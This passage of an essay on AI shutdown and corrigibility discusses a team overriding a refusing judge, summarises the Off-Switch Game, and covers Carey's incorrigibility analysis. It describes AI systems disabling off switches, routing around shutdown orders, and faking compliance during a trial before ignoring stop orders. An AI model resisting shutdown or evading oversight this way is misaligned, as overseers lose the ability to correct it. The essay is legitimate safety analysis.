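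The team also fears a rival, which is about to launch an AI with a goal that researchers have shown would lead to something far worse than extinction. Nobody has found any problem with the goal of the team's own AI, so the team disables the judge and launches. In this scenario, the goal of the team's AI is also terrible, and the judge was right to refuse.

Cederborg calls the launch in the story a calculated risk in response to a real danger. He agrees that avoiding such races would be a very good idea, but thinks nobody can plan on the assumption that an attempt to avoid them will succeed.

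The team could misapply the threshold rule by underestimating R, the cost of running the system if people do reject it. It probably sets R low because nobody has found a flaw in its goal, but a genuine rejection would suggest that the goal has a flaw everyone missed. The team should therefore estimate R as though the judge were right. With these invented figures, raising R from 10 to 40 while A stays at 40 would lower the threshold from 80% to 50%.

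The team might also count the rival twice. The extrapolated people may know everything the AI knows, including how dangerous the rival is. If they reject the system anyway, they have already considered what is likely to happen when it stops, so the team shouldn't lower R because of the rival. If the team learned about the rival only after the extrapolation, it could rerun the procedure with that information, which would be better than guessing what people would have said.

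A judge might refuse every proposal because it is broken, or because the team keeps showing it versions of one bad design. The team could learn more by asking it about a harmless system, such as the tide predictor from the consistency tests. If the judge refused that as well, the case for a malfunction would be much stronger. The test would take little time, so pressure from the rival would be a poor reason to skip it.

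It might also be possible to make stopping less harmful. Cederborg says that if research had shown all the available goals to be bad, the team would at least have had a chance to look for another way to prevent the rival's launch, even one that was expensive or less likely to work. Suppose that negotiating with the rival would cut A from 40 to 20, with R still at 10. The threshold would fall to 67%, and an output at 72% would justify stopping. The team disabled a sound judge because nobody had worked out in time which goals are safe to give an AI, and Cederborg concludes that adding a judge doesn't make that work any less urgent.

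### Stopping a system that people depend on

Yudkowsky's claim that a refusal leaves humanity no worse off applies only before the final launch, and there may be no clear moment when that launch happens. Bostrom models a single launch for simplicity, but he notes that superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and deployments as it becomes part of the economy. In that case A would rise gradually, as hospitals retired their old equipment and fewer people remembered how to manage without the machine.

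Suppose the invented costs are A = 1 and R = 20 before anyone relies on the system, so the threshold is 5%. Five years later, an abrupt shutdown would interrupt medical care and food supplies, so A has risen to 30 and the threshold to 60%. A stop output that gives a 46% probability of rejection is no longer enough. The team would obey a stop output in the first year but override one backed by the same evidence in the fifth, only because people had become dependent on the system. That is especially troubling if becoming dependent is what they would object to.

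A slower shutdown would help. If the system handed its work back over two years, A might fall to 3 and the threshold to 13%, though people would have to live with a machine they reject in the meantime. Extrapolated people who wanted the machine gone would presumably want a slower shutdown too if they knew that patients depended on it. But "stop" alone could mean switching off tonight or winding down over several years, so the procedure ought to report which one people want.

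The team can also keep A low from the start by paying for backups it hopes never to use, like the backup procedures for the Airbus A310's flaps. Backups for a whole economy would be far more expensive, and a company competing for customers would be tempted to drop them.

### The off-switch game

A running system might also be able to prevent its own shutdown, so it matters whether it has a reason to allow one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch.

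Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human would allow a good plan and stop a bad one, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other two options when the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way.

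Human judgment is imperfect, as a value procedure would be. If the human makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth:

8 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 8 − 14e

This is better than acting at once when e is below 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold rule gives the same limit with A = 10 and R = 30. So a robot with real doubts should defer even to a rather poor judge.

A robot that is confident in its plan should defer only to a very reliable human. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, the human must make mistakes less than about 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

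They also derive a general formula for the benefit of waiting, on the assumption that the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

benefit of waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, E[π′] is the average rate at which π rises as the plan gets better, and P(C) is the probability that the human contradicts the robot's best guess. If lightning controlled the switch, π would not depend on the plan, so the first term would be zero and each intervention would be a loss. A stop output from a random crash is also unrelated to the plan, so deferring to it helps only by luck. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

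Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but one that underrates its own judgment is of little use, and the loss grows as it has more options to choose from. Their model also makes the human the robot's only source of information about what is valuable. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. An AI with a value procedure would have such a source in its own prediction of what people want, and it might treat a programmer's order to stop as weaker evidence than that prediction.

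### When the machine's model is wrong

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it represents its own uncertainty correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when an AI represents that uncertainty incorrectly. The AI in the paper also tries to learn what a human wants, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has corrupted its reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. The AI doesn't account for the possibility of this error.

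The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. With the sign error, the AI scores the two possibilities as 2 and 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases this loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average however she plays. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty AI scores disobeying higher.

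The result is different if the programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI does something else. She then gets 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach its goal by a route where nobody can order a shutdown, it takes that route and the expected loss returns.

Carey considers two ways to prevent this by changing the AI's rewards. The programmers could give it a large reward for shutting down, but then a sound AI would shut down too and be of no use to anyone. Or they could make the reward for shutting down exactly equal to what the AI would have expected from continuing, which is called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, this works if the AI loses something by avoiding the off switch, but fails if it gains even a little, perhaps by reusing the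 switch's parts.

Testing the AI's model might not reveal the fault either. Under one proposal, the AI follows human orders for a trial period and acts on its own judgment afterwards only if it could have predicted those orders accurately. Carey imagines an AI that treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly during the trial, then acts on its own judgment and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the AI would ignore every later order to stop.

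Carey recommends a separate shutdown module, small and simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. The AI would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to avoid it. He thinks such a design is feasible, but leaves it to future work.

Such a module could back up the implicit escape hatch in Yudkowsky's design. But it would also obey a mistaken order, or one from somebody who had stolen the controls. In Carey's example, stopping a working AI would lose at most 2, while failing to stop a faulty one can lose 50. The module would be harder to justify on an AI system that ran hospitals, unless the hospitals could manage without that system.
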